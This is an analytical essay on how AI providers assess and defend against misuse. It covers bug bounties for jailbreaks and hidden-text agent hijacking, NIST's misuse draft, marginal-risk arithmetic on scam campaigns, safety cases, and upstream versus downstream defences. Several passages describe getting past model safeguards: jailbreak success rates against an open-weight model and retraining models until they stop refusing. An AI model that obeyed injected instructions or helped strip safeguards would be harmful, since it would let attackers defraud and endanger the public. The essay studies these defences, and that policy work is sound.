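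In October 2025 Google moved AI into its own bug bounty programme. The top reward is $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. It goes to researchers who can alter a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Gemini. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google also pays for attacks that copy a model's parameters, but not for jailbreaks. Two Google executives, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), announced the programme in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, where they warned that scammers and state-backed attackers were exploring ways to harm people with AI.

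OpenAI has since come closest to paying for misuse reports. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose real risks without being security vulnerabilities. The main category is attacks that use hidden text to hijack an agent and make it leak a user's information or do something harmful. The attack has to work at least half the time. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans. Ban evasion matters to third parties because a ban is one of the few ways to stop a persistent misuser. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

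The Safety Bug Bounty still excludes general jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some of them in private campaigns about biological weapons. In one campaign, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten questions on a list about biological and chemical dangers. Researchers had to apply or be invited, and had to keep all their findings secret. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the private biology bounty permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

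OpenAI's payments for ordinary security flaws have risen further. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that typical rewards for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled in November. An exceptional critical flaw can now earn a base reward of $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses.

### Is exclusion from a bounty neglect?

The vendors have a reasonable defence. Bounties work best for flaws that are rare, easy to verify and fixable one at a time, and jailbreaks are often none of these. A company that paid for every jailbreak might spend a lot on slightly different wordings of the same trick, and would still have to retrain the model or build a new filter to stop them. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI's rule that it rewards bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general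 product improvements".

Google makes a similar point. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google "cares deeply" about jailbreaks but thinks a bounty is the wrong format for them. It prefers that people use the reporting button in the product, which also records the model and the context. A bounty is a small part of what a provider does about misuse. The same companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and reward tables don't include that spending.

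The defence doesn't explain everything. Hidden instructions in an email exploit a basic weakness of language models, so they are also hard to fix one at a time, yet OpenAI pays for such attacks when they work half the time, and Microsoft rates the worst of them as critical. One obvious difference is that the victim of these attacks is a customer. The biology campaigns also weaken the defence. OpenAI made jailbreaks suitable for a bounty by writing the questions in advance, so that anyone could check whether an attempt had succeeded. It could presumably do the same for some kinds of malware or fraud, although dual-use code would make it harder to write questions that only an attacker would ask.

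*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that labs should at least pay for evidence that a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It also objects to OpenAI's requirement that attacks work half the time, since a terrorist group needs only one success. At the time of writing, OpenAI's safety bounty had paid six rewards, and the recent average was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the critique, is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but it adds that few people may know about the bounty, or that OpenAI may be reading its own rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*,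 but it is much older than the safety bounty, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

The rewards are $172,000 for a flaw that endangers OpenAI or its customers, $50,000 for one that might help somebody make a biological weapon, and nothing for a jailbreak that helps a fraudster. These amounts are a poor measure of how much harm a company expects, because they also depend on how scarce the necessary skill is and on what a criminal would pay for the same flaw.

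These bounty rules are close to what the owner-loss view would recommend. A company that cared only about its own losses would pay for reports of stolen models, attacks on its customers, and the few kinds of misuse severe enough to ruin it, and would take other reports through a feedback form. But a company that cared a lot about strangers and thought bounties were a bad way to find jailbreaks could have almost the same rules. Spending on safeguards against small, scattered frauds would distinguish the two companies much better, because those frauds cost the provider almost nothing.

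## The view that harm to the public should be modelled directly

Small frauds against scattered members of the public add little to a provider's own losses, which is the main reason to count harm to the public directly. On this view, a provider's assessment of misuse risk should start from what could happen to people outside the company and count their losses in full, whether or not the provider will have to pay for them. If a fraudster's letter costs a pensioner $800, the assessment records $800. The provider may still decide that preventing such frauds would cost too much, but it then knows roughly how much harm it is accepting on other people's behalf. Keeping fewer logs would not lower the assessed harm, because it would not reduce the victims' losses.

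Somebody has to model the public harm even if the provider only responds to fines, as defenders of the owner-loss method would say it should. They would leave legislatures and courts to decide what a stranger's safety is worth. But a legislature can't set sensible fines without some idea of how much harm the misuse does and how much of it a safeguard would prevent, and the provider has much of that information.

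### Hazards and threats

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that safety methods are better suited than security methods to exploring the harms an AI system might cause, because engineers use safety methods to protect people from a system and security methods to protect the system from attackers. In safety engineering, whose terms she uses, a hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. Threats to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability can be one type of hazard, since someone who tampers with a control system may injure people. A hazard analysis can therefore contain a threat model, but a threat model has no obvious place for harm done by a system that nobody has tampered with.

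Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car gets into the appropriate lane before a turn. An accompanying safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. That road user neither owns the car nor rides in it. Without the safety requirement, the car could change lanes as its designers intended and still run the other road user off the road.

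A hazard analysis begins with the conditions under which a system is supposed to work, which engineers of self-driving cars call its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on a city street or in snow. Analysts list the hazards that could arise in the intended conditions and rate each for severity and likelihood. They then decide how much risk is tolerable and add safety functions wherever the risk exceeds that level.

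General-purpose models are an awkward fit because they have no such domain. Khlaaf thinks they have too many possible applications for their risks to be evaluated as a whole, so she wants a separate assessment for each intended use. But fraud is not an intended use, so an analyst who assessed only intended uses would again miss the harm to the pensioner. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points to a remedy in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard on safety aspects, under which designers should also anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. That would include fraud, since it is now easy to foresee that people will use chatbots for it.

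A bigger difficulty is that safety engineers mostly deal with accidents. They can measure how often a brake fails, and installing a better warning light doesn't make brakes fail in new ways. But a scammer blocked by a filter will reword his request, so a safeguard's failure rate depends on how hard people try to get around it. Khlaaf leaves room for threat modelling within a hazard analysis, and misuse requires a lot of it. She criticises the scores that security engineers give to threats as subjective, but her own method needs a likelihood for every hazard, and she calls estimating failure probabilities in AI systems an open problem.

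### The AI Security Map

Modelling harm to the public directly requires a list of possible harms and victims. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) provides one, developed at KDDI Research, the research arm of a Japanese telecoms company. One half of the map covers the information system and lists nine properties that an AI system should have, including confidentiality, integrity, availability, accuracy and controllability. The other half covers external influence and lists 36 negative impacts. Of these, 12 fall on consumers, meaning people and organisations that use AI, 13 on non-consumers, 9 on society and 2 on the companies that provide the systems.

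Most of the harm to consumers in the map starts with a failure, such as a loss of integrity that makes a model give false answers. Kato and colleagues found that non-consumers can be harmed even when every property of the system holds. For four of the 13 impacts on non-consumers, the map lists properties that a wrongdoer exploits by misusing a working system. For example, a criminal who gets malware from a model relies on the model's accuracy and availability, so improving these increases the harm to his victims.

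The researchers identified and classified the impacts by hand from existing papers and guidelines. Their counts are a poor guide to who suffers most. Violations of non-consumers' privacy take up four rows, while all their financial losses share one, so a pensioner's lost savings and a ransom that closes a factory fall in the same row. Several impacts, including cyberattacks and disinformation, appear under both non-consumers and society. If the researchers had divided financial harm as finely as privacy, the total for non-consumers would have been higher even though the harm was the same. Kato and colleagues acknowledge that the map doesn't yet show how large any impact is.

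The map is also weaker on remedies for misuse than on the harms themselves. One impact on non-consumers is that criminals use AI-written emails or AI-generated audio to trick them into handing over confidential information. The defences listed against this include encryption, anonymisation and making a trained model forget particular data. These keep personal data away from the model, which might make a scam less personal but wouldn't stop anyone from writing it.

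### NIST's draft on misuse

NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives developers a procedure for assessing public harm. The guidance is voluntary and meant for makers of large general-purpose models that could pose serious dangers. NIST wants them to protect public safety, which it says includes security, economic security and public health. The draft covers harms that have yet to happen, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, and harms that already occur, such as sexual images of real people made without their consent. NIST's older definition of information security risk does not cover the people in such images.

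NIST also distinguishes unauthorised access, such as stealing the model, from unauthorised use, in which someone misuses legitimate access, for instance by jailbreaking the model or violating its terms of service. A fraudster with a paid account would fall under unauthorised use.

The draft sets seven objectives for developers. They should identify potential misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access if necessary, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse afterwards, and disclose how they do all this. Only the third objective, which covers theft of the model, would be immediately familiar to a traditional security engineer. NIST's concern there is that a thief could misuse the model, and it gives little attention to the developer's loss of a valuable asset.

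NIST assigns most of the work to the initial developer, which knows the model best and controls its first release. Other companies along the supply chain also have roles. Cloud companies can guard the model's parameters. App stores and sites that host models for download can set terms of service and watch for misuse. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own safeguards. NIST also includes outside evaluators, academics and government agencies. Members of the public, who include the likely victims, can report misuse they observe, but NIST gives them no part in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

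The draft also recommends bounties for flaws that could lead to misuse, including weaknesses in safeguards. These bounties would cover many jailbreaks that the large vendors' public bounties exclude.

NIST appears never to have finished its guidelines on misuse risk. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that announced the second draft on 15 January 2025, invited comments until 15 March. Five days after the announcement, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the guidelines. NIST has continued to work on parts of the subject. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, it invites comments on a new draft until 22 February. (SI stands for "super intelligence".) Earlier that month, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that covers both cyberattacks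 on these systems and harms from their misuse, so incident responders may come to handle both.

### Marginal risk

NIST applies the draft only to marginal risk, *H*₁ − *H*₀, where *H*₁ is the harm expected with the model available and *H*₀ is the harm expected without it. Subtracting *H*₀ keeps an assessor from blaming a provider for every fraud its users commit, since many of those users would have committed fraud without the model.

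The marginal risk from a model can be large even when all the information it gives an attacker is already public. NIST therefore tells assessors to consider whether the model would let an attacker work on a larger scale, more often, at lower cost or to greater effect. It also tells them to consider how many attackers there are and what other obstacles they face. For example, someone with instructions for a chemical weapon still needs the chemicals, and NIST thinks existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the risk far more than a model does.

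Nobody can observe *H*₀ once the model is in use, so its estimate depends on what the assessor thinks the attacker would have used instead. A chatbot that writes fluent phishing emails in forty languages may add a lot of harm compared with a search engine, but it adds almost nothing compared with a rival's chatbot that does the same. NIST allows both comparisons, because its baseline includes existing models as well as other digital tools. Every provider can therefore point to the others' models and report that its own adds little.

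### A worked example with scam messages

Suppose a provider wants to know how much harm its model does by helping people write targeted scam messages. The figures are invented, but the steps follow NIST's recommendations.

The provider first describes the actor, a small criminal group that wants money, writes poor English, and has bought a list of 10,000 email addresses with their owners' names and employers. The provider then lists what the group has to do and where the model would help.

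| Task | Help from the model | What else limits the group |
|---|---|---|
| Get names and addresses | Little | The price and quality of stolen lists |
| Write a message for each person | A lot | The group's time and its English |
| Get the messages delivered | Little | Spam filters |
| Answer the people who reply | A lot | The group's time and its English |
| Collect the money | None | Banks' fraud checks |

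The baseline is the harm the group would cause without the model. It would send everyone the same clumsy message, and 0.5% of recipients would fall for it. Those 50 victims would lose $800 each, or $40,000 in all. With the model's help, the share rises to 1%, and 100 victims lose $80,000. The model has therefore added $40,000 of harm. In general, if a campaign reaches *N* people, the share who fall for it rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and each victim loses *L*, the added harm is *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*.

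Suppose that the provider adds a filter and some account checks that block 60% of such campaigns, and that a blocked group goes back to its clumsy message. The safeguard then avoids 60% of the $40,000 in added harm, or $24,000 per campaign on average, and $16,000 remains. The victims still lose $56,000 on average, which is that $16,000 plus the $40,000 that the group would have stolen without the provider's model and that the provider can't prevent.

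If the provider faces 1,000 such campaigns a year, the safeguard saves the public $24 million. A provider that expects to bear about two cents of each dollar of harm would save only about half a million. If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, the company should buy it on the public-harm view and reject it on the owner-loss view. (Both calculations leave out the honest customers whom the filter would annoy.)

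Working through the steps also shows which assumptions matter. If a third of the blocked groups switch to another model that helps them just as well, the safeguard avoids $16,000 per campaign instead of $24,000. The number of campaigns matters even more. The group used to spend weeks on one campaign, and with the model it might run three in the same time. Total losses would then rise from $40,000 to $240,000, an increase of $200,000, which is five times the original estimate of added harm. A tester who checked only whether the model writes more convincing messages would miss most of this added harm.

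Dollars are a convenient measure here, but they count the $800 loss the same whether it was a tenth of someone's savings or all of them, and they are close to useless for measuring the harm done by sexual images. NIST suggests that assessors use qualitative estimates as well as numbers, which is probably the best anyone can do for such harms.

### Safety cases for rare, severe harms

Fraud is common enough to measure by counting victims. There is no known success rate for AI-assisted pandemics, so a provider needs other evidence to judge whether its safeguards against them are good enough. One approach is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades.

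*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) sketches a safety case for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant. The developer hires a red team, a group of testers who play the attackers, and measures how much effort they need to get past the safeguards. It feeds the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how many would-be attackers that much effort would put off and how far the risk falls as a result. The developer repeats the estimate while the assistant is in use, so that it can respond when somebody finds an easier jailbreak. It concludes that misuse risk is low, an argument that stays valid only as long as the estimates do.

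Counting the attempts a safeguard prevents can overstate how much it reduces risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people a year would try to cause a catastrophe with an unprotected model. Ninety are casual, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and ten are determined, each with a 5 in 10,000 chance. Together they have about a 1.4% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. A safeguard that takes weeks to defeat deters all the casual attackers and none of the determined ones. Attempts fall by 90%, but the risk falls only to about 0.5%, a reduction of less than two thirds, because the people who persist are the ones most likely to succeed.

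The argument also depends on how well the red team represents real attackers. NIST warns that a developer may be unable to match an attacker's time, resources and specialist knowledge, and suggests making up for this by giving the testers extra access or an easier task. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety, with a larger one for harms that are more severe or less certain.

A developer usually has more than one safeguard to include in the argument. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, covers four: removing dangerous material from the training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, and control over who gets access. It also covers evaluations before release, which inform the choice among the others. A red team that attacks only the finished chatbot tests the safeguards together, and may not discover that one of them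 was providing all the protection.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

A safety case has to conclude that the remaining risk is low enough, but calculating the risk doesn't determine how low is enough. Singhal thinks current practice goes wrong in how it decides this. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, safety means freedom from intolerable risk, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Computer security engineers, however, commonly work from a policy, written by the system's owner, that divides the system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones. Singhal compares this to a gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure, but people are safe only if the owner doesn't shoot anyone, which depends on laws, training and norms.

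The leading AI companies now publish frameworks for dangerous capabilities. According to Singhal, each framework sets capability thresholds for the company's models, including some for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and commits the company to particular safeguards once a model crosses one. These frameworks focus on harm to the public. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also focuses on risks to society. It lists four that providers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

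These companies clearly don't define risk by their own losses, but their thresholds are so high that they again exclude the harm to the pensioner. Ten thousand campaigns like the one in the example would add $400 million of harm, far below a threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. A provider can follow such a framework fully and ignore fraud, though it may well deal with fraud under another policy.

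Singhal objects that the frameworks look more like security than safety even for catastrophic misuse, because each company judges its models against standards that it wrote itself. Meta, for instance, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides which levels are acceptable. Singhal's objection seems too harsh on the frameworks as a whole, since a company that plans for the possible deaths of thousands of strangers is doing more than guarding its own property. But Singhal is right that each company decides how much risk to tolerate. NIST's draft has the same gap. It asks developers to keep risk within their own organisation's tolerances, which may reflect legal obligations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among five changes that the Center wanted NIST to make.

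However, nobody can look up how much harm society tolerates. People accept thousands of road deaths but very few deaths from nuclear power. Someone has to turn these attitudes into a threshold, and a company will set it if nobody else does.

### Are the inputs only guesses?

A critic could object that nobody knows how many scam campaigns a language model assists, what share of recipients would have fallen for the message scammers used before, or how many people want to start a pandemic. A threat model built on guesses can justify almost any safeguard, or having no safeguards at all.

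The owner-loss method has the same problem, because the owner's losses depend on the same unknowns. To forecast what it will pay for misuse, a provider must roughly estimate how often misuse will happen and how much damage it will do, as well as how often investigators will trace the damage and how much a court will award. A long record of past lawsuits would let it skip the first two estimates, but no such record exists for new kinds of misuse.

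Rough inputs are also good enough for many decisions. In the scam example, the safeguard costs $5 million and saves an estimated $24 million. Even if it saved only a quarter of that, the $6 million saving would still exceed the cost. The provider would do better to spend its research budget on whichever guess could reverse the decision. Some inputs can be measured, at least approximately. Researchers can run trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model, and a provider can count the accounts it bans for fraud, although that count leaves out everyone it failed to catch.

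For rare catastrophes, the objection is harder to answer. The estimate of expected harm is a hundred times higher if each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success than if it has a 1 in a million chance, and there is no track record to support either figure. A provider that wants to release a model can choose the lower figure, or a generous baseline, and outsiders couldn't prove it wrong. A margin of safety helps only if it is large, and the provider chooses its size.

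NIST suggests that developers compare their past risk assessments with what happened after they or others released similar models, where that information is available. If a provider published the comparison, outsiders could at least see whether the provider's errors tended to favour release, though this would become clear much sooner for fraud than for pandemics.

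## The view that defences belong where the harm lands

However carefully a provider estimates the harm to the public, it can change only its own model. The people it blocks may go elsewhere, as spammers did when mail servers stopped relaying their messages. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, therefore wants policy to concentrate on what happens after attackers get what they want from a model. On this view, a country should reduce fraud mostly by improving its banks and mail systems, and should protect itself from hackers by repairing its software.

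Rescorla accepts that guardrails (safeguards such as refusal training and filters) are "modestly effective" on models that a provider runs on its own computers. But an attacker can instead download an open-weight model, leave out the filters, and retrain the model until it stops refusing. This is fairly easy and does little damage to the model's other abilities. Uncensored versions of popular models are already online, and nobody can recall them. So guardrails can at most push a capable, well-funded attacker onto a slightly worse model that they have to run on their own computers.

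Guardrails differ a lot, though "modestly effective" may be a fair average. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, when the organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked AI models for help preparing terrorist activity, almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it competes with Zhipu, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques. Still, the result suggests that a provider's safeguards can be much more than modestly effective,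 and that attackers blocked by one model can switch to a less protected one.

### What a model can't see

Another argument for this view would hold even if nobody could download a model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, is in itself an ordinary email. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a document. The harmful part is in the document, which the model has no access to. The only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails would be to make it refuse to write emails at all.

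Training the model to resist jailbreaks wouldn't help in such a case, because no jailbreak takes place. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They still want models to refuse to produce material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also think a provider can detect misuse more easily afterwards than at the moment of the request, because it can then look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes at the attack itself.

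Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or setting around it, so blanket statements either way don't help. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the two kinds of work upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety examines the model apart from any particular use. Downstream safety assesses a system where people use it, as engineers do with a self-driving car and its roads.

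Changes in the models have done more to weaken the 2024 argument. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a model writes one email and a person does the rest. An agent that builds the fake website, sends the emails and answers the victims has most of the context that the email writer lacked. A careful attacker can split the job between several models, but then he has to do more himself. Narayanan and Kapoor also reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. That judgment is out of date, since Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software without human help. The point about emails still seems right for a fraudster who asks for one email at a time.

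### Where else each harm can be stopped

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic account of downstream defence. It divides the path to harm into five stages: a company develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Refusal training, filters and limits on access act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes existing capabilities as given and acts on the last three.

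Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. The company could make its employees' names and addresses harder to find. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance, because it makes the misuse itself more difficult. The company could also train staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open the most sensitive files. Both are defence, because they reduce the chance that the emails succeed. Finally, it could keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in can't be sure what he has stolen. Bernardi and colleagues call this remedy.

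The points of defence for the harms most often discussed belong to very different organisations:

| Harm | Later point of defence | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by email | Mail filters; checks on unusual payments | Mail companies; banks | The victim may insist on making the payment |
| Fraud by cloned voice | Proof of who is calling | Phone companies | The caller can say he has lost his phone |
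| Break-ins to computers | Patches, which are corrections to faulty software | Software makers write them; each computer's owner installs them | Many owners install them late |
| Biological attack | Control of materials; screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Suppliers, DNA companies and governments | An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check |
| Sexual images of real people | Removal from websites and apps | Platforms and app stores | Somebody has usually seen the image by then |

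These defences work whichever model the attacker used, and even if he used none. A bank that stops a pensioner's transfer to a stranger doesn't need to know who or what wrote the letter that persuaded her. The bank also has better evidence than the model's provider had, because it can see that a customer who normally pays routine bills is about to send away her savings.

Downstream defenders can also use AI. Rescorla suggests having models rewrite old software in programming languages that prevent whole classes of common errors. Such rewrites used to take too much engineering time, but developers recently used an Anthropic model to move Bun, a widely used program, from one language to another in under two weeks. It is less clear that the new code will be more secure, because there is too much of it to review easily.

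### How good the substitutes are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters in November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

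Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This matters little for misuse, because a blocked fraudster can use only the models he can get. The tests may also overstate the abilities of open models, which is a more serious concern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

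In cybersecurity the gap seems wider than Raschka's three months. Barry compared models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months for an earlier GLM model, down from six to ten months for previous open models. The two organisations use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

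A developer can make an open-weight model a worse substitute by removing dangerous material from its training data, a safeguard that users can't simply switch off. According to UK AISI, such filtering can be more than ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training. It may work better for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised, than for hacking, which probably depends more on general programming skill.

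### The scam example with switching

In the invented scam campaign, a provider's filter and account checks avoided $24,000 of harm on average, assuming that blocked groups go back to their clumsy messages. If half of those groups switch to an equally good open model instead, the average falls to $12,000. In general, a safeguard avoids *b* × (1 − *s* × *q*) × *A* of harm, where *A* is the harm the original model adds without the safeguard, *b* is the share of campaigns blocked, *s* is the share of blocked groups that switch to a substitute, and *q* is the fraction of the original model's added harm that the substitute adds.

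The estimates of how far open models trail closed ones help estimate *q*. For a break-in that only the newest models can carry out, *q* may be close to zero for several months. For scam letters it is probably close to one, because a letter can work without being the best that any model could write. The lag therefore hardly matters for fraud, where the important unknown is *s*, the share of fraudsters who bother to switch.

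Even so, with 1,000 campaigns a year, the safeguard costs $5 million and saves the public $12 million if half the blocked groups switch. It remains worth buying until almost four in five switch.

Suppose banks now begin to stop 30% of all payments to scammers. Without the provider's safeguard, each campaign would take $80,000, so the banks save $24,000 of it, including part of the money that the scammers would have stolen without any model. The provider's safeguard is then worth less, because the banks would have stopped some of the same payments. If half the blocked groups switch, the safeguard saves a further $8,400 per campaign instead of $12,000, or $8.4 million a year, which is still more than it costs. If the banks stopped 60% of payments, the safeguard would save only $4.8 million a year, less than it costs. Whether a provider needs a particular safeguard depends partly on how many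 of these payments banks stop. That supports the downstream view, but a provider can't drop its safeguards merely because banks could do more.

### What a delay is worth

A safeguard that attackers get round after a few months may still help if defenders use those months well. Anthropic tried to give defenders that time with Claude Mythos Preview, which it says was the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish. It announced the model in April 2026 but released it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and no meaningful safeguards.

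In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) had argued in June that debating restrictions on one closed model had little point while open ones were catching up. The 10,000 vulnerabilities are a good partial answer to that argument. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for the same reason, so that defenders can use the most capable models while attackers have only older ones. They present adaptation as a complement to safeguards on models, and delay helps make adaptation possible.

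But defenders also have to patch the vulnerabilities they find, and users have to install the patches. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studies the time between Mozilla publishing a patch for its Firefox browser and users receiving it. During that time, anyone can read the patch and work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 did this by itself for about $1,000 of computing, and produced a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited it. Patching is the main downstream defence against break-ins, but here attackers could use the patch to find the vulnerability. Mozilla could shorten the delay, but a hospital with old equipment can't update everything at once.

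The results so far are mixed. In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A wave of critical vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He points out that a browser flaw is only one step in an attack, because a hacker still has to get people to visit a page that exploits it. That seems a fair reason to expect more trouble rather than collapse, but a few weeks is too short to settle the matter, and nobody knows how many attacks the five-month head start prevented.

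### Casual and determined misusers

Rescorla claims that it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. But many people who misuse a chatbot are not sophisticated, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. To get around it, they would have to find an uncensored model and a computer that can run it, and the most capable models need specialised hardware.

These obstacles are shrinking. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions with every guardrail removed are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so users don't have to remove the guardrails themselves. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop. The obstacles that remain would be unlikely to stop a criminal group that already buys stolen address lists.

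A safeguard on a popular product seems to stop a lot of casual misuse, but to do little about people who make a hobby or a business of it. Sexual images provide some evidence for this. Rescorla reports that when X, the social network, built in the image generator Grok without effective limits on explicit pictures, users made such images on a large scale from ordinary photographs that people had posted. Open image models could already do this, so many of those users had presumably not wanted it enough to go and find one. People who had joined a site devoted to such images were already committed, and research that Rescorla cites found no overall fall in activity when one such site, Mr. Deepfakes, shut down, because its users moved to other sites.

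### People with no later defence

A bank might stop a fraudulent payment, but the woman in a fabricated sexual image has no equivalent protection. By the time she asks a website to remove the picture, her classmates or colleagues may have copied it, and removing it doesn't end the humiliation. Platforms can automatically block copies of images in a database of known material, but a newly generated image isn't in any database. They can do even less about pictures that people send in private messages.

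A woman whose photograph could be used to generate a nude is best protected before the image exists. A model can't tell whether the person in a photograph has consented, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew their original claim that such images were an exception to their argument. But they think it is acceptable for a model to refuse to generate any nudes, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd. Rescorla largely agrees, and thinks it most practical to focus on mainstream platforms, including the AI services that generate the images. So even the leading advocates of downstream defence would put it upstream in this case.

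Biological weapons raise a different difficulty, because a failure could kill very many people and nobody can reverse a pandemic as a bank can sometimes reverse a payment. There are several later points of defence, such as controls on materials and DNA orders, and Rescorla expects them to provide most of the protection because he doubts that people trying to build such weapons will respect limits on models. But it would be reckless to drop an upstream safeguard unless those controls are very good.

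It is also still possible to restrict open-weight models that nobody has released yet. Rescorla argues that restricting open-weight models can't keep them from criminals, because capable ones are already widely available. This is convincing for models that are already out, but much less so for a future model that could do something none of them can. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the American government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. If blocked attackers turn to open models, reviewers should worry about those most, although a voluntary American review has little influence over a Chinese company.

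### Who pays for the later defences

If a provider does nothing about malware, every hospital and small business has to patch faster, hire more security staff and train its employees, even though many of them have never used the provider's model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". One of their examples is that people can no longer trust a video just because it looks real. They think developers should, morally, bear some of these costs, since they profit from the good uses of AI, but the law has no tool to make them do it.

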